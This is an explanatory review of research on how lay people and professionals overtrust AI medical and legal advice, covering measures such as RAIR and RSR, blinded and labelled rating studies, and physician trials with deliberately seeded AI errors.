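# User overtrust and automation bias toward AI-generated medical and legal advice

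## What overtrust and automation bias mean, and how they are measured

Overtrust in AI advice means trusting it more than its accuracy warrants. It matters most when a mistake can do serious harm and the person asking cannot easily check the answer, as is usual in medicine and law. The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs), such as the model behind ChatGPT, which are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. Research on overtrust began before LLMs, with pilots and their instruments, and now covers doctors, lawyers, patients and people in legal disputes.

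Asking a chatbot about health is now common in the United States. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults in late June and found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the Pew Research Center asked in February whether people ever use chatbots "to get medical advice", only 20% said yes. Regular use is growing. In a second poll, published in June, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for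 health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

There are fewer figures for law. The best recent ones come from JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a survey of 3,287 people that the British law reform charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the last two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. A smaller share of these chatbot users had gone to a solicitor (33.9%, against 44.6% for everyone else), but they drew on more sources of help on average (3.7 against 1.9), and only 6% had relied on the chatbot alone. Likewise, 58% of the people who had used AI for physical health told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor.

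### Trust and reliance

None of these figures measures overtrust, because a person can ask a chatbot a question and ignore the reply. Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person believes the advice or its source, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is a behaviour, whether the person acts on the advice or changes an answer to match it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, take this distinction from the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, and add that trust is a broad impression of a system while reliance involves a fresh judgement in each case. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which fits patients and litigants fairly well.

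People may trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. A tenant may think poorly of chatbots and still send a letter that one drafted, because the deadline is tomorrow and no adviser is free. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Trust ratings are therefore only a weak guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between participants' scores on a scale measuring trust and intention to rely and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice.

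A high trust rating also cannot show overtrust unless the accuracy of the advice is known. In the KFF poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Either group's level of trust might be closer to the AI's actual reliability. Even when accuracy is known, a trust rating does not convert exactly into a percentage of correct answers. A clearer sign of overtrust is that people rate wrong answers as highly as right ones.

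Stated distrust is just as hard to interpret. New Law Journal (2025) reported that 77% of more than 2,500 UK adults told the polling firm YouGov in January 2025 that they did not trust AI to provide legal advice. The sixth of disputants in the JUSTICE figure who used a chatbot could all belong to the minority who voiced no distrust, or many people could be using advice they say they do not trust.

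Experiments on AI advice can show different things. A reader who rates a text highly without knowing who wrote it has judged only the text. If the same reader rates it higher once a source label (a statement of who wrote the advice) names an AI, the reader is deferring to the AI. Neither rating involves acting on the advice, so an experiment can show that people follow wrong advice only if it has them make a decision.

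Such experiments are harder to design for health than for many other subjects. Zhou and colleagues point out that people looking for health information often lack the knowledge to verify an LLM's output, so the real decision may be whether to ask an LLM at all. People who can't verify an answer have to rely on other signs, such as its tone, the source label or a disclaimer that the AI can err or is not a qualified professional.

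### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Overtrust is one cause. Haste is another, since a person with no time may skip the check even if they don't especially trust the machine.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in work on aviation. They worried that pilots would use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation and process control, where operators supervise a plant through its instruments. They treated automation bias together with complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, draw on that review in describing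 automation bias as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible.

In a 2012 systematic review, Kate Goddard and colleagues examined clinical decision aids, software that offers a doctor a diagnosis, a dose or a warning. They proposed measuring automation bias by counting "negative consultations", in which a person has the right answer, consults the aid and changes to a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues give the rates in that review as 6% to 11% across medical disciplines. They also cite a pooled estimate, from fields such as electrocardiogram reading and drug administration, that faulty aids raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. These figures come from aids older than LLMs, and a fluent paragraph of advice may not have the same effect as a warning box.

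Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. For example, a doctor who has correctly recognised a blood clot in the lung changes the diagnosis to pneumonia because the aid suggests it, or a lawyer cites a precedent in a court filing that an LLM made up.

An error of omission occurs when a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. For example, a doctor might prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously after the prescribing software raised no alert. A dismissed employee might ask a chatbot about bringing a claim, get an accurate account of the law that leaves out the time limit, and file too late. Errors of omission are harder to catch than errors of commission because every sentence on the screen may be true, and the missing information is not there to check.

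The opposite failure is under-reliance, the rejection of good advice, as when a chatbot correctly tells a patient to call an ambulance and the patient stays at home. Older work on automation calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Raees and Papangelis link disuse to algorithm aversion, a readiness to regard a machine's advice as inferior. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) observes that a user who strongly resists AI may avoid misleading advice but also miss useful corrections. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious will therefore tend to replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

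### RAIR and RSR

To separate the two failures, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. The usual experiment therefore has two steps. The participant first answers a question, then sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers know the right answer, and in many studies they deliberately put mistakes, called seeded errors, into the advice to see whether people catch them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with two or more steps.

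Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates for data of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

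A person who could always tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applied the same formulas to lay people choosing between diagnoses of the common cold, influenza and dengue.

Both rates count only cases in which one party was right and the other wrong. An older and still common method counts any final answer that agrees with wrong advice as over-reliance. But a person who gave the same wrong answer before seeing the advice was not misled by it. According to Raees and Papangelis, Schemmer and colleagues object that the older method cannot distinguish discernment from mere overlap between the person's answers and the machine's.

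There is less agreement on how low an RSR must be to indicate automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an LLM's answer. The physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the LLM was wrong, an RSR of 64.6%. On Goddard's measure, all 17 are instances of automation bias. Chanda and colleagues use the term only for indiscriminate deference, with a high RAIR and an RSR near zero, so they conclude that their physicians did not show it.

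The stricter usage has some merit, since a person can check carefully and still be persuaded of a falsehood. The looser one has the advantage of counting the outcome patients care about. Under either usage, the rate depends on the denominator. Those 17 lost answers are 35% of the 48 cases in which the LLM could have misled a physician who was right, but 2% of all 736 decisions in the study.

Two-step experiments are also limited because many people ask the chatbot before forming a view. These people have no initial answer to abandon, so neither rate can be computed for them.

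When the advice is a number, such as a patient's risk of cancer, researchers often use the "weight of advice" instead. This is how far the person moved their estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A doctor who starts at 20%, reads 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 for advice in general, and 0.54 for general practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk. The weight by itself doesn't show whether people should have changed their estimates.

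### From the two rates to accuracy

RAIR and RSR describe a person's habits. Whether those habits raise or lower accuracy depends also on how often each kind of disagreement comes up. Every decision falls into one of four groups, according to whether the person was right at first and whether the AI was right. Suppose that where both were right, or both wrong, the advice changes nothing. Where the person was wrong and the AI right, a share equal to RAIR turns from wrong to right. Where the person was right and the AI wrong, a share equal to 1 − RSR turns from right to wrong. Hence:

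Net change in accuracy = (share of cases with person wrong and AI right) × RAIR − (share of cases with person right and AI wrong) × (1 − RSR)

In an invented example, a person makes 100 decisions, gets 70 right unaided, and has an RAIR and an RSR of 60% each. The AI is right on 20 of the person's 30 errors and wrong on 10 of their 70 correct answers. The person switches to the AI's correct answer in 60% of the 20 cases, gaining 12, and gives up their own correct answer in 40% of the 10 cases, losing 4, for a final score of 78.

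A worse AI might be right on only 5 of the 30 questions the same person got wrong, and wrong on 30 of the 70 they got right. With the same habits, the person would correct 3 errors but lose 12 correct answers, and their score would drop to 61. For someone with these habits, advice raises the score only if the AI is right on more than two of their errors for every three of their correct answers it contradicts.

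The example poses a problem for equating good reliance with good results. The first AI is right on 80 of the 100 decisions (20 of the person's errors and 60 of their correct answers). Someone who followed it blindly would score 80, while the person who tried to tell good advice from bad scored 78. Raees and Papangelis deny that such compliance is appropriate reliance, however well it scores, and the second AI gives a reason to agree with them. It is right on 45 decisions, so someone who followed it blindly would score 45, while the more discerning person would score 61. Blind followers are only as accurate as the AI they follow, and patients and clients seldom know how accurate that is.

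The formula's one simplification is that answers change only where the person and the AI disagree. This was nearly true in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the one case where the published counts allow a check. The LLM was right in 171 cases where the physician was wrong, and the physicians adopted its answer in 110 of them. Subtracting the 17 losses gives a predicted gain of 93 correct decisions out of 736. The actual gain was 87, because in six cases the physician and the LLM had both been right and the physician changed to a wrong answer.

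## How lay people judge medical and legal advice from AI

Researchers who study lay people seldom collect the numbers this formula requires, because most of them ask people to rate a piece of advice without first asking what they would have done. Ratings can still show what makes advice convincing. In two studies, one of medical answers and one of legal advice, readers who did not know the source rated AI-written text above text by professionals.

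### Medical answers with the source hidden

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer health questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". An answer counted as high-accuracy if nobody chose "No" and at most two chose "Maybe". 56% of the answers were high-accuracy and 44% were low-accuracy. The researchers drew 30 answers of each kind, added 30 by HealthTap doctors, and ran three online experiments with about 100 people each. Each participant read ten questions with their answers.

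In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, about what chance would produce. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second, 96 people rated the answers on five-point scales without knowing the source. Trust averaged 4.26 for high-accuracy AI answers, 4.06 for low-accuracy AI answers and 3.85 for doctors' answers. Only the gap between the high-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' was statistically significant. Willingness to follow the advice averaged 4.00, 3.85 and 3.68 in the same order, and these averages did not differ significantly. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people overtrust AI answers and consider them as valid as doctors' answers despite the AI's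 low accuracy.

One sign of overtrust in the ratings is that readers trusted low-accuracy answers only 0.2 points less than high-accuracy ones, so they distinguished the two poorly, if at all. But an answer could be labeled low-accuracy even if no physician had found an error in it. The physicians chose "Maybe" for information that was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation, and one "Yes" with three "Maybes" was enough for the low-accuracy label.

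The grading may have been too harsh, because the four physicians knew they were judging an AI. When three of them also graded the doctors' answers, the AI answers averaged 7.00 out of 9 for accuracy and the doctors' 8.12. Six other physicians, who did not know who had written each answer, gave the AI answers an average of 8.11 and the doctors' 8.24, which was not a significant difference. The doctors' answers scored about the same both times, so the second group was probably not just more lenient. Some AI answers may therefore have been put in the low-accuracy group because the graders knew their source. If so, lay readers who trusted those answers were not making much of a mistake.

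The doctors' answers also set a low standard for comparison. They were forum posts averaging 47 words, and some were careless. One about taping an athlete's fingers has several misspellings, and another repeats the patient's whole question. Readers said they understood the doctors' answers less well than the AI's. But a clumsy answer can still be the better one. When asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin), a HealthTap doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed".

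People may still have differed in their willingness to follow the three kinds of answer, even though the experiment found no significant difference. With 96 readers, it could easily have missed a modest one, and the p-value for willingness to follow was .094, fairly close to the usual threshold of .05.

The experiment could not show that people defer to AI, because participants did not know AI was involved. The questions about following the advice began "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question," so people who said they would follow GPT-3's answer were picturing a doctor.

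### Legal advice with the source hidden

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, found a similar preference in law among 288 people living in the United Kingdom, using a newer model. They prepared 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts in a Reddit legal advice forum. GPT-4o and three UK lawyers, one for each field, answered every question in about a paragraph.

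In the first experiment, 100 people rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. The half who did not know the source gave GPT-4o's answers 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. The other half saw a line naming the source, and gave GPT-4o 7.42 and the lawyers 7.30, which is not a significant difference. In a second experiment, 78 new people rated answers without knowing the source, and again rated GPT-4o higher, by 7.08 to 6.82.

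Naming the source seems to have helped the lawyers without hurting the AI, but the evidence is thin. The test for whether the label changed the preference only just reached significance (p = .04). The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was 1.58, which the researchers class as "anecdotal" evidence.

In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each text was to come from an LLM or a lawyer. Given one text from each source, a typical participant would rate the correct one as more likely to be a lawyer's 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some readers in the earlier experiments may therefore have partly recognised the AI's writing and preferred it anyway. Others may have been misled, since three of GPT-4o's answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment.

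Schneiders and colleagues do not know why people preferred the AI's answers. The AI's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (an average of 124 words, compared with 170) but scored as harder to read, and readers may have mistaken complexity for quality.

One of the planning questions shows how such a preference could harm the person asking. Someone is building a fence, the neighbour objects to the colour, and the council has refused planning permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets the requirements of a 2015 order, which limit its height but not its material or colour. There are exceptions for listed buildings, conservation areas and national parks, and the lawyer warned that ignoring them could lead to enforcement action. GPT-4o's answer did not question the council's refusal. It cited planning Acts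 that let councils enforce conditions, advised the person to comply, and suggested consulting a specialist.

In a conservation area, the two answers would lead to much the same result. Elsewhere, a person who followed GPT-4o's answer would give up a fence they may have been free to build. A lay reader has little chance of catching this error of omission, because the AI's paragraph doesn't mention whether the fence needed permission.

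In a similar example, a person whose father got a traffic ticket cited "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and described an offence of obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaches of traffic orders for particular roads.

Two examples can't establish how often the AI's advice was worse, and Schneiders and colleagues did not score any of the advice for correctness. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether the preference for GPT-4o was overtrust.

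### When readers know that the advice comes from an AI

Experiments that vary only the source label usually find that people rate advice lower when it is labeled as coming from AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient received advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, people rated the credibility of the advice at 3.53 when it came from the human nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. They were also somewhat more inclined to say that the patient should take the human nurse's advice (3.36 out of 4, against 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT). The AI nurse did no better than ChatGPT on either measure, despite being described as a medical specialist.

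Other researchers have also found that people are wary of AI in medicine. Schneiders and colleagues describe a study by Reis and colleagues in which participants considered medical advice less reliable and less empathetic if an AI had been involved, even under a physician's supervision. They also describe an experiment with 1,183 people, in which Riedl and colleagues found that participants preferred a human doctor to a doctor assisted by AI, and preferred either to an AI alone. By contrast, Logg and colleagues found that people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm, but their tasks included numerical estimates and forecasts, which are very different from deciding what to do about a worrying symptom or an eviction notice.

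These findings are compatible with the preference for AI text, because people can like what an AI writes and still discount it once they learn where it came from. Experiments that hide the source compare readers' judgments of texts by different authors, whereas labelling experiments change only the stated author of the same text.

Shekar and colleagues' third experiment shows both effects. They told 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. The table gives the average trust ratings. Its first column shows the ratings from the second experiment, in which a different group saw no label.

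| Real source of the answer | No label | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

When the answers had no label, high-accuracy AI answers scored 0.41 higher than the doctors' answers. Labeling the AI answers as written by an AI instead of a doctor lowered their score by 0.45. The two effects roughly canceled out, so with truthful labels the AI's high-accuracy answers scored 4.10 and the doctors' scored 4.15. In the legal ratings, GPT-4o likewise had a clear lead when the source was hidden and almost none when it was shown.

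An AI label is therefore a weak safeguard against overtrust. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, the AI label significantly lowered trust, compared with the "Doctor" label, only in the high-accuracy AI answers, which deserved trust most, and not in the low-accuracy ones. None of the labels significantly changed how willing people said they were to follow any kind of answer. Landrum and colleagues' participants preferred the human nurse but still rated both AI sources above the midpoint for competence.

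The same participants also judged advice by whether it matched their expectations, and this mattered about as much as the source. They rated intuitive advice 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice 3.12. The gap was widest, at 0.48, for a patient with chest discomfort. The intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Both versions were accurate, so the experiment did not test whether people reject wrong advice. But it suggests that wrong advice from a chatbot would probably seem credible to a patient if it confirmed what they already believed.

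Some people view AI more favourably than the averages suggest. Participants who were more sceptical of doctors and medical treatment tended to consider the AI nurse more competent, although the correlation was weak (r = .18). Such people may be less likely to check an AI's advice with a doctor.

### When people use a chatbot to make a decision

The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that research on symptom assessment relies largely on people's stated intentions. That research includes experiments in which people intended to follow advice from chatbots less than advice from physicians.

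In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. The study used ten scenarios, in which participants had to identify the condition and choose a course of action, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance.

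When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified the condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either task. They may have done worse at identifying conditions, since people who used search engines succeeded more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

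Most of the gap has causes other than overtrust. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the models named a correct condition in 65% to 73% of their conversations with participants. The drop from 94.9% to that level, about 22 to 30 points, is a communication problem, since the models gave worse answers when they had to rely on what people told them. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and often found users giving incomplete or incorrect information, though the models sometimes misled users as well. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean says in Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), adding that doctors are trained to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

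The remaining fall, from at least 65% to under 34.5%, happened after a correct condition had appeared in the conversation. These people had good advice available and did not use it, which is under-reliance, though some may have followed a wrong suggestion from the same conversation instead.

Overtrust could also have done harm in the 27% to 35% of conversations in which the model never named a correct condition. Anyone who would have recognised the condition unaided, but dropped it because of the chatbot, would lower RSR (the share of right answers that people keep when the AI is wrong). A comparison with a control group cannot show how many people did this.

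Trusting the models more would have helped people decide what to do next, but someone who always took the action the models chose on their own would still have been wrong in nearly 44% of cases.

Poor communication and overtrust can also combine to cause harm. Two participants described the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), to GPT-4o. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to get immediate medical attention. The other described a "terrible headache", and the model said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room. The second participant didn't mention that the headache was sudden, but a real patient would have come to harm only if they trusted the reply.

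The models in this trial date from 2024, and OpenAI told Riddle that it has since addressed some of the concerns. Better models may not close the gap, since these already identified nearly every condition when given the full facts. Better models could still help by asking better questions. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on exam-style questions and on messages written the way a patient would write. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They argue that this resulted in large part from an exam format that barred the chatbot from asking clarifying questions. Their experiment did not test how people would read the replies and decide what to do.

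A larger trial comes closer to measuring overtrust directly. According to its listing on the trial website Syfrah, it aimed to recruit 6,360 people. Participants would give a diagnosis and a care decision for a case, look the case up with either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and then answer again. With a record of what DeepSeek told each person, the researchers could calculate both RSR and RAIR (the share of wrong answers that people correct when the AI is right).

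Lay people leave out important facts in legal questions too. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analyses 3,847 queries that 1,252 people sent to GPT-4 through Frank Bold, a Czech legal organisation. About 70% contained no facts of the case. Many may not have needed them, since 65% asked for general information and not for advice, but a person with a dispute usually needs an answer that fits their circumstances. In *LexPilot* (2026), a study of Chinese civil law consultations, models that lacked essential details often gave generic advice without mentioning the gap, or went straight to predicting the verdict. The person asking may not realise that adding a date or a clause from the contract would change the answer.

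*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how Reddit users deal with legal advice from AI. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other users to assess the advice before they acted. Others acted on the advice because it read like a lawyer's work and reassured them. People who post about their legal problems on Reddit are not a random sample, so the study is better evidence of how overtrust can happen than of how common it is.

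*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, gives a rough idea of how many people rely on chatbots for legal help. Of more than 900 people surveyed, 21% had asked a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of those considered the advice credible and acted on it. The survey did not establish whether the advice was correct. In an experiment for the same thesis, people said what they would do about a legal problem and then consulted a chatbot, but the experiment measured only their opinion of the advice.

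## What doctors and lawyers do when the AI is wrong

Doctors and lawyers can check an AI's advice more easily than their patients and clients can, because they know the subject and where to look things up. In experiments, doctors reject many wrong suggestions but still follow a sizeable share of them. Similar experiments with lawyers are rare, so most of the evidence about lawyers comes from court rulings.

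### Physicians given deliberately wrong diagnoses

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint that later appeared in *NEJM AI*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to spot them, according to the trial's registration on Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

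Three graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Physicians who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had the same unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Some physicians may also have avoided the errors by not consulting ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

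The comparison group had error-free AI advice. The abstract of a talk by Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, wrongly describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians". The trial measured the effect of errors in the AI advice, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better with no AI.

An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included a group without AI. Among 58 physicians trained to use LLMs, those with an LLM scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so these physicians also failed to use some of its good advice.

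The seeded-error group's 73.3% was higher than this 42.6%, but it was also higher than the score of the earlier physicians whose LLM had not been tampered with. This suggests that the cases, the physicians or the grading differed between the trials, so the comparison doesn't show that even badly flawed advice is better than none.

### Advice that comes with citations

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues used an assistant that made its own mistakes. The assistant searched clinical guidelines and a textbook, then showed its answer with the passages it cited. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions.

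Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only 17 of those 23 changes followed wrong advice, so only those 17 count toward RSR. Their RAIR was 64.3%, almost the same as their RSR of 64.6%.

The assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), as calculated from the published counts. The physicians were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by copying every answer.

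Before making a final decision, each physician judged whether the cited passages supported the assistant's answer. That judgement went with a large difference in what they did next:

| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI's answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician first wrong: switched to the AI's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
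| AI wrong, physician first right: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought they saw support, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to answer the question. Citations, which are meant to make answers easier to check, may have made some wrong answers here more convincing.

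The evidence for that is suggestive at best. The lower row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and nobody randomised whether a passage seemed supportive. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the assistant's answer, so some may have been persuaded first and then read support into the text. No group saw the answers without citations, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would have resisted the same wrong answers more often without them.

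Results in ordinary use could be better or worse. The physicians had to rate every passage, which a busy doctor might skip. But the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and seeing those names might have given the passages more authority.

### Why one study found a loss and the other a gain

The formula for net change in accuracy explains most of the contrast. In Chanda's study, the AI assistant was right in 171 cases where the physicians were wrong, and wrong in only 48 where they were right. With RAIR and RSR both near 64%, the physicians' accuracy was bound to improve. Qazi and colleagues inserted errors into the advice for half of one group's cases and compared that group with physicians whose advice contained no deliberate errors.

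Suppose Chanda's physicians had taken part in Qazi's trial and behaved the same way. Unaided, they would be right 70.8% of the time. With right advice, they would correct 64.3% of their errors, raising their accuracy to 89.6%. With wrong advice, they would keep 64.6% of their right answers, and their accuracy would fall to 45.7%. A group given wrong advice in half its cases would average 67.7%, compared with 89.6% for a group given only right advice.

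The gap between the two groups would be 22 points, close to the 18.3 points that Qazi and colleagues found for first-choice diagnoses. But the group with the flawed advice would do only 3 points worse than with no AI. Compared with no AI, the same habits could produce a gain of about 12 points with a good assistant and a small loss with one that is wrong half the time. That small loss becomes a large one when the comparison is with perfect advice. The real rates would differ somewhat, since physicians may find seeded errors easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

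The formula also suggests that experts have less to gain, because they make fewer errors for an AI to correct. This fits *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, in which LLM suggestions improved diagnoses by less experienced physicians but not by specialists. The improvement was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

### Estimates made under time pressure

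A doctor can be influenced by wrong advice without adopting it. Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number seen beforehand, and Rosbach and colleagues measured it separately from automation bias. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit each.

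To measure automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 67 of 560 cases, an expert first disagreed with the AI about which side was correct, then switched to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, or about 7% of all estimates. This rate has a different denominator from RSR.

On this measure, following the AI did more harm than good. But the mean error in the experts' percentage estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Both results can occur together because estimates can improve for most images while a few cross the threshold in the wrong direction.

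Anchoring was much more widespread. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. Final estimates shifted toward the AI's figure even when that figure was poor, though less strongly.

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases in each condition. It did seem to make the resulting errors larger (27.8 points from the truth on average, against 19.4), but with so few cases this difference could easily be chance. Time pressure also raised the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The 7% may be too high, because an expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may cross the threshold without the AI's help, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided.

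### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In the studies so far, physicians never learned whether the advice had been right. In practice, they might discover that an AI is unreliable by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

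In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with treatment and 20% without it, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive". Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment.

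In the second, with 118 other physicians, the treatment did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the treatment at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero.

Attitudes to AI did not explain the results. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were no more influenced by its labels than other physicians, so stated trust was again a poor predictor of reliance.

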